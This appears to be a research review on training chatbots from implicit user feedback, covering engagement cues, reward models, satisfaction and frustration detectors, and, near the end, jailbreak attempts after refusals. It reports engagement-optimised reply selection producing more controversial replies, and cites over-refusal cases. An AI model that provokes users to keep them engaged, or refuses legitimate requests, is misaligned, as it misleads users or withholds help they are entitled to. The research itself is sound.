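Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested what happens when a chatbot favours replies that keep users engaged. They used BlenderBot, a social chatbot that Meta had put online, and had 3.1 million of its replies from August 2022 to January 2023 along with what users wrote back. They marked each reply as good or bad by what came next, in several ways:

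- The "replied" cue marks it as good if the user wrote anything more.
- The length cue requires a next message of at least 20 words, or at least five in a second version.
- The sentiment cue requires at least five words that an automatic classifier rates as positive, or as positive or neutral in a looser version.
- The joy cue requires at least five words that a classifier of emotions rates as joyful.

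For each cue, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the mark from the conversation so far and the chatbot's reply. They left BlenderBot itself unchanged. It wrote 20 candidate replies, and the program chose the one the classifier scored highest.

Five crowdworkers per comparison judged whether the chosen reply or an ordinary BlenderBot reply was more sensible, engaging and friendly. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the behaviour in the replies, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

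| How the reply was chosen | Win rate | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| BlenderBot's own probabilities | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 43.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Next message of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Next message of 5 words or more | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
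| Positive or neutral, 5 words or more | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| Positive, 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Joyful, 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Rewarding the chatbot just because the user stayed did not improve quality, and it made controversial replies about 1.4 times as common. Pang and colleagues suspect that such replies provoke the user into answering again. They also acknowledge that a long message from the user may be a tirade against the chatbot. Even so, crowdworkers most liked the replies chosen to elicit long messages, so long messages are some evidence of quality. Choosing replies to elicit joy improved quality nearly as much and halved the controversial replies.

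Only the win rates of +12.0 and +9.5 were statistically significant at the 5% level. The behaviour figures are based on about 200 replies per row, so the rise in unfriendly replies from 9.0% to 12.5% is about one standard error and could be due to chance. The fall in controversial replies under the joy cue is about two and a half standard errors.

The "replied" cue left little room for improvement. Ordinary BlenderBot replies already scored 0.957 out of 1 on it, and choosing the best of 20 raised the average only to 0.999. The cue also has a credit assignment problem, because every departure counts against the last reply, even if an earlier one caused it. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) notes the same problem in satisfaction scores for whole conversations.

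Classifiers also struggled to predict these reactions. On test sets with equal numbers of good and bad marks, where guessing would be right half the time, they were right 60% to 76% of the time. Predictions of how much longer the conversation would last were right less than 60% of the time, evidently because whether people keep talking depends on much besides the reply. The researchers abandoned those predictions.

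The gains and the side effects could be partly separated. When Pang and colleagues excluded chosen replies that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, the lead of the 20-word cue grew from 12.0 points to 15.9, and that of the joy cue from 9.5 to 16.8. This suggests pairing a cue with a filter for unwanted behaviour. But a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid talking about an injustice or a bad day. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to today's chatbots, because BlenderBot was far weaker and picking the best of 20 candidates changes behaviour less than reinforcement learning can.

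### The problem of missing negatives

Pang and colleagues counted every missing reply as negative feedback. The absence of a favourable cue is also hard to interpret. A user who copies an answer probably liked it, but many users like an answer without copying it. The log therefore contains some positive examples and many unlabelled ones, but no certain negatives. Methods that need the user's next message don't work when the user never wrote one.

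Wang and colleagues designed their 2026 method, ImplicitRM, for this situation. It treats a recorded cue *Y* as the product of two hidden facts, each equal to 1 or 0:

$$Y = Y^{*}\times T$$

*Y\** is 1 if the user liked the answer, and *T* is 1 if she was ready to copy an answer she liked. People often copy a good answer to a factual question, but few copy a chatbot's remark about their weekend, even if they enjoyed it. Standard methods for learning from positive and unmarked examples typically assume that every unmarked example is equally likely to be positive. That assumption fails here because how often people copy answers they like depends on the kind of request.

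Let *p* be the probability that a user likes a given answer (the preference) and *t* the probability that she is ready to act (the propensity). Each case belongs to one of four groups, and only the first produces a copy. Leaving out a small constant that the researchers add to the formulas, an answer that nobody copied belongs to each group with these probabilities:

| Group | Liked it? | Ready to copy? | Probability if not copied | With *p* = 0.7 and *t* = 0.2 |
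|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Negative and active | no | yes | (1 − *p*)*t* / (1 − *pt*) | 0.07 |
| Positive and passive | yes | no | *p*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *pt*) | 0.65 |
| Negative and passive | no | no | (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*) / (1 − *pt*) | 0.28 |

In the last column, users copy the answer 14% of the time (0.7 × 0.2) and like it without copying it 56% of the time. The probability that a user liked an uncopied answer is therefore 0.56/0.86, or 0.65. If the propensity to copy a liked answer were 0.9, that probability would be only 0.19. A developer who treated every uncopied answer as disliked would be wrong about two thirds of the time in the first case and about one fifth of the time in the second.

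ImplicitRM trains two estimators, one for *p* and one for *t*. Each is a small network that reads a frozen language model's representation of the request and the answer. The preference estimator later serves as the reward model. At each step, the program uses the current estimates to work out the probabilities of the four groups, holds them fixed, and then adjusts both estimators to fit them. For *N* answers, the preference estimator minimises

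$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[w_i\log p_i+(1-w_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

The weight *w* is the probability that the user liked the answer, given the log. In the example, it is 1 for a copied answer and 0.65 for an uncopied one. The propensity estimator minimises the same kind of loss, but replaces *w* with the probability that the user was ready to act.

Wang and colleagues prove that, if the group probabilities are correct, the preference loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss a developer would compute from the users' true preferences. In the example, copied answers contribute 0.14 × 1 and uncopied ones 0.86 × 0.65, which add up to 0.70, the true preference. The proof also assumes that, for a given request and answer, whether a user likes the answer is independent of whether they are ready to act.

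The condition is hard to meet because the correct probabilities depend on the preference that the method is trying to learn. If users copy a certain kind of answer 14% of the time, a preference of 0.7 with a propensity of 0.2 fits the log as well as a preference of 0.2 with a propensity of 0.7. The formulas treat the two quantities symmetrically, so a developer needs outside knowledge, such as explicit ratings for a sample of answers, to determine which is right.

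The reported results are good. The researchers used three public datasets to measure how much of the variation in true preferences each method explained, where 1 means all of it.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat uncopied answers as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best rival method on each dataset | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

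Removing either the allowance for liked but uncopied answers or the learned propensity lowered the last figure from 0.79 to between 0.65 and 0.68. The method helped most when cues were rare. On UltraFeedback, it beat the simplest approach by about 0.65 when 10% of liked answers produced a cue, and by about 0.10 when 90% did.

However, the copying in these experiments was simulated. Wang and colleagues took datasets with explicit labels and hid most of the information in them. By their description, the chance of an action depended on whether the answer was liked, and they then randomly adjusted the number of visible cues. The simulation doesn't reproduce the contrast between factual questions and open chat that motivates the method. It also makes every cue a true positive, whereas a real user may copy an answer to mock it or to check it elsewhere. The researchers leave noisy cues, such as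 misclicks, for later work.

Another test used the reward models to train two chatbots with reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B, responded safely to 93% of the harmful requests in HarmBench when trained with ImplicitRM, compared with 91% with the best rival and 84% with the simplest approach. The "preference" in this test was a label for how harmful each answer was. A real person who asks for something dangerous would be more likely to copy the harmful answer than the refusal, so the result doesn't imply that training a chatbot on what users copy makes it safer.

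### Checking endings and return visits against satisfaction

A developer could resolve some of these doubts by asking users how a conversation went, then comparing each user's answer with how the conversation ended and whether that user came back. Few studies from 2025 and 2026 do this. Most compare one behaviour with another, or compare some users' ratings with other users' behaviour.

*Learning from AVA* (2026) reports on an AI assistant for research on policy and development, and treats return visits as a behavioural sign of satisfaction. About 73% of the assistant's users came for a single session. Yet 72% of the 100 people who answered a pop-up survey were satisfied and would recommend the tool to a colleague. Satisfied users may have been more likely to answer the survey, but the figures still make it doubtful that most people who never returned were unhappy.

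The Allen Institute for AI runs two research assistants, one that finds scientific papers and one that writes reports with citations. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed the assistants' logs and used clicks on links to papers as the main measure of success, because these clicks strongly predict that a user will return. Thumbs ratings appeared on fewer than 2% of outputs and predicted return less well. But this checks one behaviour, clicking, against another, returning. If a researcher reads the whole report on the page and leaves without clicking, her visit counts as a failure, even though it is what Li and colleagues call good abandonment.

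Return visits are somewhat related to the feedback people give explicitly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) found that new users of Meta AI who gave more "love" reactions or thumbs-up were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days after their first use, and those who gave more thumbs-down were less likely to be. The analysis controlled for first-day use, but people who click on hearts may still be enthusiasts who would have come back anyway. Return visits are also a common product target, so companies have a reason to study them whether or not they reflect satisfaction.

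Among the software developers in *Reading Between the Lines*, the sentiment of a person's early messages explained only about 2% of the variation in whether they returned in a later period (a correlation of 0.15).

Users who don't answer surveys may also be less satisfied than those who do. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) examined nearly 9,000 customer-support conversations at a consumer-goods firm. Satisfaction averaged 3.62 out of 5 in the surveyed conversations, but 2.91 when GPT-4.1 rated every conversation. Part of this gap could come from GPT-4.1 rating more harshly than users would, since Chen and colleagues found that language models gave coding sessions lower scores than the users did.

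The study by Chen and colleagues is the most direct comparison, because it has ratings and behaviour for the same sessions. Ratings were slightly higher when the agent pushed code to a shared repository, a sign of finished work, but the correlation was only 0.12. Chen and colleagues also trained models to predict ratings from 15 features, including the user's sentiment, the number of messages and signs of progress on the task. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with the actual ratings. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, and rated sessions contained more user messages than unrated ones, so people who gave up quickly are probably underrepresented.

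## Frustration, complaints and rephrasing

A user who stays and complains gives a developer more information than one who leaves. Frustration here means displeasure that the user puts into words, from a plain correction to an insult. Many corrections show no anger, and some dissatisfied users just ask again without mentioning the problem.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues sort these reactions into five categories, four negative and one positive. In the invented examples below, a man has asked a chatbot for a train from Leeds to York after 6 p.m., and it has offered one at 9 a.m. The last column gives each category's count among the 101 cases that the researchers labelled by hand.

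| Category | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Find me an evening train from Leeds to York." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification that the answer should have included | "Are you sure there's nothing later?" | 24 |
| Points out the error and corrects it | "No, I wanted one after six." | 18 |
| Points out the error without correcting it | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Praises the answer (once the chatbot has found the right train) | "Perfect, thanks." | 9 |

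The researchers left out an earlier scheme's category for cases where the user ignores an error and carries on. Finding such cases in a log requires first knowing that the answer was wrong.

The scheme also ignores how angry the user is. "That's wrong" and "wrong again, you useless machine" belong in the same row, and the insult adds no information about which train the man wanted. "You idiot, I said after six" is ruder than "that's wrong" but more useful, because it contains the correction.

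Other schemes give anger more weight. *BoRP* (2026), a method for evaluating chatbots, uses a five-point rubric that gives the lowest score to conversations with insults or sarcasm and one point more to those with clear obstacles. A user who swears about a typo could therefore produce a lower score than one who calmly reports a dangerous mistake. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) avoids this problem in its rubric for coding agents by recording frustration, corrections and requests to undo the agent's changes as separate yes-or-no items. A request like "Please revert that" is good evidence that the user didn't want the change, even though it is polite.

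### Is a follow-up question a complaint?

In one LMSYS conversation, a user said they wanted to know how the chatbot worked. It replied that it was a language model trained on a large amount of text, and invited more specific questions. The user then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?"

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' automatic method marked this message as a request for clarification, which counts as negative feedback. The researchers had read it as a new request with no feedback, but they call the case debatable because the question might point to something missing from the answer. By Peng and colleagues' stricter standard, it would probably be neutral. In the BoRP rubric, a deeper question that builds on the answer earns four points out of five. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) also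 treats follow-up questions as a possible sign of satisfaction, because a good answer can make people curious.

The 101 hand-labelled cases contain about ten negative cues for every positive one if the 24 requests for clarification count as negative, but only about two if they count as positive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues place these requests between praise and the other complaints, because asking for clarification suggests that the answer was heading in the right direction.

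A developer can often tell whether a follow-up question signals a failure by checking whether a good answer would already have contained the information. If a user had said he was travelling on Sunday, "Does that one run on Sundays?" points to a failure. If he hadn't mentioned the day, he may just be planning his trip. The detector therefore needs the original request as well as the question.

### From voice assistants to learned rubrics

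Engineers had several cues that users were dissatisfied with voice assistants before chatbots became common. Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, list signs of dissatisfaction with Amazon's Alexa. A user might interrupt a response, cancel it, abandon the conversation, rephrase the request, or begin the next one with "no" or "I said". Other signs come from the system itself, such as a reply that it doesn't know something, a long delay or no reply at all.

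Any of these signals can mislead, since a user might interrupt because the doorbell rang. Park and colleagues reduced such noise by training a second model to predict, from the request and its context, whether the detector would flag the turn, then keeping only the flagged turns that this model predicted with high confidence. This tends to keep complaints about a song title that Alexa repeatedly misunderstands, because the title helps predict them, and to drop interruptions caused by a doorbell, which are unrelated to the request.

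This filter removes false alarms caused by accidents but not those caused by habits. If people regularly cut off a weather report once they have heard the temperature, the interruption is predictable from the request, so the filter keeps the false alarm. Park and colleagues took the detectors of dissatisfaction and rephrasing as given and left out their details, so the paper doesn't establish how reliable the original cues were.

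Lin and colleagues had a language model work out the signs of satisfaction for itself. Their method, SPUR, starts with conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. GPT-4 reads each one and gives up to three reasons for the rating, based on how the user behaved. It then condenses these reasons, batch by batch, into a rubric of ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. Finally, it applies the rubric to unrated conversations. For each sign that it finds, it gives a score from 1 to 10 for how much the sign affects the user's overall satisfaction, and absent signs score 0. The total is

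$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{10}s_i-\sum_{j=1}^{10}d_j$$

where *sᵢ* are the scores for satisfaction and *dⱼ* those for dissatisfaction. If a user says thank you (6) but also repeats a request (8) and points out an error (5), the total is 6 − 13 = −7.

The researchers tested whether SPUR could predict users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose chatbot. They learned the rubric from less than 1% of the 50,000 conversations. Their F1 score combines precision (the share of a detector's flags that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases it finds), and is averaged over liked and disliked conversations, weighted by how common each was.

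| Method | Ratings predicted correctly | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model trained on other people's preferences | 52.0% | 52.7 |
| GPT-4 with two rated examples | 68.8% | 61.9 |
| GPT-4 with basic instructions | 73.7% | 68.3 |
| A linear model trained on numerical summaries of the text | 72.5% | 73.3 |
| SPUR | 77.2% | 75.4 |

SPUR was probably only about seven percentage points more accurate than a program that gives every conversation the more common rating without reading it. Two weaker methods in the same comparison got about 70% right, with a weighted F1 of about 58. If 70% of the conversations had the more common rating, such a program would score almost the same as those two methods.

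All twenty signs were statistically related to the thumb ratings, but some may be unreliable evidence about a single conversation. For example, a sudden end counts as a sign of dissatisfaction, but a user who asked for an oven temperature may also leave as soon as she has it. The rubric also depends on the product. For a booking chatbot, GPT-4 learned signs such as failed bookings and false confirmations. On three datasets of booking and recommendation conversations, rubrics learned from the same dataset scored 9% to 21% higher in weighted F1 than the Copilot rubric.

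SPUR has only two labels, satisfied and dissatisfied. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) had to treat SPUR totals near zero as neutral to compare SPUR with methods that have a neutral class. A developer who labels single messages needs a neutral class, because most of the follow-up messages that Peng and colleagues sorted were neutral.

Running GPT-4 on billions of conversations would be expensive, so Lin and colleagues trained small classifiers to reproduce its labels for two of the signs, gratitude and negative feedback. When compared on pairs of messages, only one of which GPT-4 had labeled as negative feedback, the negative feedback classifier scored the labeled message higher about 92% of the time. The figure for an ordinary sentiment classifier was 74%, which suggests that complaints often don't sound negative. A week of using the classifiers in production showed that users gave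 more of their praise by clicking and more of their criticism in words. Developers who rely only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would therefore miss much of the criticism.

### How often detectors and people agree

In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted SPUR's rubric to single messages. They used GPT-4o to check 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one exchange for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. It found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447.

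Researchers usually check such labels with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of cases on which they agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people each mark 20% of messages as complaints. If they marked messages at random, they would agree on 68% of them, mostly because both would leave the message unmarked. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement.

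| Labellers | What they labelled | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | Feedback or none | 0.65 |
| Two people (Liu and colleagues) | Feedback or none | 0.70 |
| Two people (Liu and colleagues) | Positive, negative or none | 0.74 |
| Two people (Liu and colleagues) | The five categories or none | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o and people (Shi and colleagues) | Satisfaction or not | 0.69 |
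| GPT-4o and people (Shi and colleagues) | Dissatisfaction or not | 0.50 |

People who share guidelines agree fairly well, but less well on the exact kind of feedback. The figures from Liu and colleagues come from about 54 of the 109 conversations they labelled, and both labellers were authors of the paper, so outside labellers might agree less. GPT-4o matched people better on satisfaction than on dissatisfaction, even though complaints are much more common. Shi and colleagues describe GPT-4o's agreement with people as similar to people's agreement with each other.

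The results depend heavily on the prompt. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed the categories from their prompt and asked only for passages that revealed satisfaction, the model returned 693 passages, and none matched the feedback they had labelled by hand. It often picked out the user's first request, which comes before any reply and so can't be a reaction to one. They also asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, hoping to discard weak cases, but it gave a 5 to over 96% of the feedback it found.

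Liu and colleagues showed that an easy test can make a detector look much better than it is. They first gave GPT-4o-mini short excerpts containing a request, an answer and a reply. Every reply contained feedback, so the model couldn't raise a false alarm, and it recognised 69.2% of the feedback. In the test mentioned earlier, which used whole conversations, its recall fell to 35.9% and its precision was 61.1%.

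Picking messages at random would have given about the same precision, since by the researchers' counts more than 60% of the messages they labelled contained feedback. Their broad definition of feedback makes this a hard test, though, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' older prompt was more cautious, with a precision of 76.0% and a recall of 27.0%. A developer with millions of conversations might prefer the cautious prompt, since missing a complaint matters little when there are plenty of others. But this works only if the missed complaints resemble the ones that the detector finds.

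### What users say they felt

So far, someone other than the user has supplied most of the labels. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 107 English conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. The researchers gave a "dissatisfied" label to each message that followed a marked answer (17.8% of 824 messages) and tested whether a program could pick out these messages.

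Each method ranked the messages from most to least suspicious. The score is roughly the precision averaged over the whole ranking. A random order would score 17.8 and a perfect one 100. The table shows how three of the methods scored when given different parts of the conversation. BERT-small is a small language model that the researchers trained on part of the data. The outlier method looks for messages that are unlike the others.

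| Method | Chatbot's answer only | User's message only | Answer and message | User's previous and current messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 32.0 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.1 with two examples | 18.9 | 26.1 | 20.7 | 26.0 |
| Outlier detection | 26.2 | 20.0 | 27.5 | 32.8 |

The best score was 33.2, well above chance but far too low to label single messages reliably. BERT-small did nearly as well when given only the chatbot's answer as when given the user's reaction to it. The scores varied by several points between test runs, and messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and test data, so small differences between scores mean little.

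GPT-5.1 was worse at identifying dissatisfaction when it could also read the chatbot's answer. In one case, ChatGPT had explained how to write a search function, and the user replied with a line of code for displaying search results. GPT-5.1 took this as dissatisfaction, perhaps because the subject had changed, but the user hadn't marked the answer as dissatisfying.

The outlier method improved most when it could compare a message with the user's previous one. For example, one user asked for an Instagram profile text for an Apple Watch shop, then replied to the result with "SHORTER". That word alone is weak evidence of dissatisfaction, but it is an abrupt change from a full request. The comparison fails when a dissatisfied user's style stays the same, as when one wrote "10 more" and then "5 more". It also brought no clear benefit in much smaller sets of Polish, Spanish and Japanese conversations.

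Labels from outside judges look more reliable than this because they measure how satisfied a user seems from the text. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a language model scored users' satisfaction, and human reviewers agreed with it in over 87% of cases. The reviewers treated words such as "no", "not" and "don't" as frequent signs of dissatisfaction. Since the model and the reviewers were both judging the text, they could agree with each other and still misread the user.

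A Japanese user in Saito and colleagues' study told the chatbot, in effect, "No, that's the one currently airing", but had not marked the previous answer as dissatisfying. An outside labeller would almost certainly call this message negative feedback. A user can also be annoyed by an answer and still follow it with an ordinary request.

People also have different standards. A strict user's 3 may mean the same as a generous user's 4, and someone who reads only the transcript can't tell which kind of user wrote it. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, 90 Chinese users rated 6,474 answers from 1 to 5 while planning trips, meals, gifts and courses of study. Automatic judges then predicted the ratings from the conversation and the answer, without the user's next message. The predictions of a method that looked up a comparable past rating by the same user had a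 correlation of 0.33 with the real ratings, compared with 0.21 for the best judge without the user's past ratings. For finding dissatisfying answers, a judge modelled on SPUR had an F1 score of 0.30, and one with a summary of the user's past ratings had 0.37.

However, self-reports aren't always the better labels for a developer. The Japanese user was not dissatisfied, but the chatbot had still misunderstood which programme they meant. A developer who wants to know whether an answer met the user's intent can treat the calm correction as good evidence that it didn't, though only the user can label how they felt.

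### The word list in Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked about 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding assistant. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the code appears to scan users' prompts for profanity, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating" and "this sucks", and to log that the user expressed negativity. It uses fixed text patterns rather than a language model.

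Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, told the magazine that the signal doesn't change how the model behaves or responds. He described it as a measure of product health that shows whether frustration rises or falls from one release to the next. He also thought pattern matching was a practical choice because it costs almost nothing, while running a language model on every prompt would be expensive.

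This is Kim's interpretation, and Anthropic didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. The article gives no evidence that Anthropic trains its models on the signal. Source code can show what a program records, but not everything a company later does with the records. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, told the magazine that a company can collect a signal for one purpose and later use it for another.

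A word list suits the use Kim describes better than labelling single answers. It will miss complaints like "please revert that" and flag a programmer swearing at his own typo. If these errors stay about equally common, the rate can still show that a new release annoys people more. The comparison becomes unreliable if the users change at the same time, since some people swear much more readily than others.

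### Messages that mislead a detector

Sarcasm makes a complaint look like praise. For example, a user might reply "Great job" after a coding agent deletes a file she needed. The words are the same as in sincere praise, so a detector has to take into account what the agent did. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' method never confused praise with complaints in their test, but the test contained only nine cases of praise.

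Because sincere praise is rare, even a little sarcasm could make detected praise much less reliable. At Peng and colleagues' rates, every 1,000 follow-up messages would include about 170 complaints and 10 messages of praise. If 3% of the complaints were sarcastic thanks and a detector counted them as praise, it would add about 5 false cases to the 10 real ones. A third of the apparent praise would actually be complaints.

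Anger at the task is also easy to mistake for anger at the answer. A programmer might follow a chatbot's advice, hit a second, unrelated fault and write, "I hate this library, it still won't build." Her message is angry and reports a failure, even though the advice was correct. She has probably accepted the advice if she next asks about the new error message, and probably hasn't if she asks for a different fix. If the chatbot's developers can run the code, they have a better test, because they can see whether the first fault is gone.

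Polite users cause the opposite mistake. "Thanks, that's lovely! Could you possibly make it a little shorter?" contains both praise and a complaint. Of the roughly 440 messages Liu and colleagues labelled, five fell into more than one category. In one, the user called an answer good and asked the chatbot to continue from step 17. The researchers gave each of the five a single label by a fixed order of priority, which discards part of what the user said. Labelling each part of a message separately would preserve it. No labelling scheme can capture a problem that a user is too polite to mention, and her thanks may even count in the answer's favour.

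The last case is a false correction. A chatbot says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney." The reply looks like the most useful kind of complaint because it says the answer is wrong and supplies another. Even a perfect complaint detector would flag it, and a developer who trained on it would teach the model a mistake.

Users know best what they wanted, so a correction like "no, I wanted a friendly letter" is hard to dispute. But they can be wrong about facts, such as those of geography. A developer can accept corrections about intent more readily and check factual corrections against another source.

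Like other complaints, corrections become less reliable as models improve. If users correct half of a chatbot's factual errors and wrongly correct 1% of its accurate answers, a chatbot that is wrong only 2% of the time receives about as many false corrections as true ones.

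## Jailbreak attempts and the refusals behind them

When a user tries to get around a refusal, the question is whether the model should have helped at all, and a developer can't look up the answer as they could the capital of Australia. The attempt shows that the user noticed the refusal and didn't accept it. This could happen in at least four situations.

A user may attempt a jailbreak because the model refused a legitimate request. For example, a dog owner asks which garden plants would poison her dog, the model declines to discuss poisoning, and she tries to persuade it to answer. Her attempt suggests an over-refusal, which the developer should correct.

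The refusal may also have been justified. Suppose a man asks for a text message that looks as if it came from his neighbour's bank. He tries as hard as the dog owner did to get around the refusal, but the developer should keep it.

Some users attempt jailbreaks only out of curiosity. For example, a student who has heard that chatbots refuse certain requests may want to see if she can trick one into answering. She has no use for the answer, so her attempt reveals no unmet need.

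Finally, the model may have refused partway through a piece of fiction. For example, a crime writer might work on a novel with a chatbot for an hour before it refuses to write the murder. This is often an over-refusal too, but fiction can contain instructions that work in real life, so the developer has to consider what the finished text would enable a reader to do.

### Who tries to get around refusals

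In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults, a sample that closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week, and 906 of these regular users gave usable answers to the main survey in June and July 2024.

The researchers first asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task. Of the 834 people who answered, 351 remembered at least one refusal. The researchers then asked only these 351 whether they had tried to make the chatbot produce something it had refused, and 231 said yes, about half of them more than once. The survey's figure of 28% is the share of the 834 who said yes. The 231 are also about a quarter of all 906 users and about two thirds of those who remembered a refusal.

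The survey asked this question only of people who had experienced a refusal, so it can't show whether refusals cause people to attempt jailbreaks. It also leaves out anyone who tried to jailbreak the chatbot before it had refused them anything.

The 231 users could give several motives. Exploring the chatbot's limits (129 people), entertainment (121) and getting specific information (120) were about equally common. Nearly half didn't name getting information as a reason. Two people added their own reasons. One was writing a book with a chatbot's help and mentioned a gory scene, and the other knew that the chatbot had misread a harmless request.

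The dog owner and the man with the fake bank message would both count as wanting information, and few people would admit to a purpose like his in a survey. Grosse and Ebert define jailbreaking broadly, as any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limits, so some of the 231 may only have asked again. They suggest "exploring a new technology" describes most of this behaviour better.

Women made up 26% of the people who had tried to jailbreak a chatbot, compared with 42% of the regular users. People who rated their own knowledge of chatbots highly were also more likely to have tried, but neither gender nor self-rated knowledge predicted jailbreaking in a regression that included several characteristics.

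### What users do next

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied what people do straight after a chatbot refuses a request. The conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and each opened with a request that an automatic moderation tool had given at least a slight risk score. A language model classified 3,046 messages that followed a refusal. Of those that weren't empty, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% escalated to a jailbreak attempt. When the chatbot had complied, only 6.5% of the next messages were jailbreak attempts.

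Other users leave after a refusal. Comparing departures after refusals with departures after answers is misleading, because people who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the chatbot does. Kireyev avoided this problem by using the randomness in chatbots' responses, since the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and fulfil an almost identical one in another. For example, two users sent Vicuna-13b the same request for a violent speech by a gangster. The model refused one user, who left, and answered the other, who continued the conversation.

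The quantity that Kireyev estimated is the average effect of a refusal on the conversations that contained one:

$$\tau = E\,[\,Y(1)-Y(0)\mid T=1\,]$$

*T* is 1 if the model refused. *Y(1)* is 1 if the user would send another message after a refusal, and *Y(0)* is 1 if the same user would send one after an answer. Only one of these can be observed for each user, so *Y(0)* is estimated from similar conversations in which the model answered. This assumes that, apart from its content and risk score, nothing about the request affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user leaves.

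Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a group of conversations. In seven, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. For one model, Koala-13b, adjustment reduced the gap from 21 points to 3. The effect also depended on the users, since refusals by the same version of GPT-4o lowered the share by 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in a sample of riskier requests.

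These figures don't measure how good the refusals were, because most people who stayed were still pressing for what the model had refused. The "replied" cue that Pang and colleagues tested would count a jailbreak attempt in the refusal's favour because the user wrote again, while a complaint detector would probably count the same message against it. Kireyev warns that someone could misuse the method to raise engagement by refusing fewer harmful requests.

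### How often refusals lie behind complaints

Liu and colleagues instead started from users' feedback and looked back at the replies before it. From each log, they sampled 1,000 exchanges that drew negative feedback, 1,000 that drew praise and 1,000 at random, then grouped the replies by similarity to find the refusals. Refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M and less than 1% in WildChat. They were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere, so most complaints in these logs are about poor answers.

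This need not conflict with Kireyev's results, because the samples were too small to reveal a modest difference. Suppose 78% of refusals and 60% of all replies drew negative feedback, which is plausible under Liu and colleagues' broad definition. Refusals would then make up 2.5% of all replies and about 3.3% of those that drew negative feedback. With 1,000 replies in each group, that difference is about one standard error.

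Their method may also have missed some refusals. Using an automatic judge, Kireyev classed about 10% of Vicuna-13b's replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M as refusals, and Vicuna-13b produced about half of that log. Part of the gap arises because Kireyev also counted refusals for lack of ability.

Users of a company's own website may meet refusals more often than WildChat suggests, because WildChat's chatbots used an API, the interface through which outside programs reach a model. *Dual Standards* (2026) tested sensitive statements on ChatGPT and Gemini and found that their websites moderated more strictly than their APIs.

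Praise can mislead a developer even more than complaints about refusals. Liu and colleagues found users praising models for complying with improper requests. In both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, praised requests were slightly more toxic than average. They were of higher quality than other requests in WildChat but of lower quality in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so praise is probably better evidence of a good answer in WildChat.

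A toxicity score can't replace judging whether a request is legitimate, though. A polite request for a fake bank message would probably score low, while angry dialogue for a novel might score high.

### Votes and ratings on refusals

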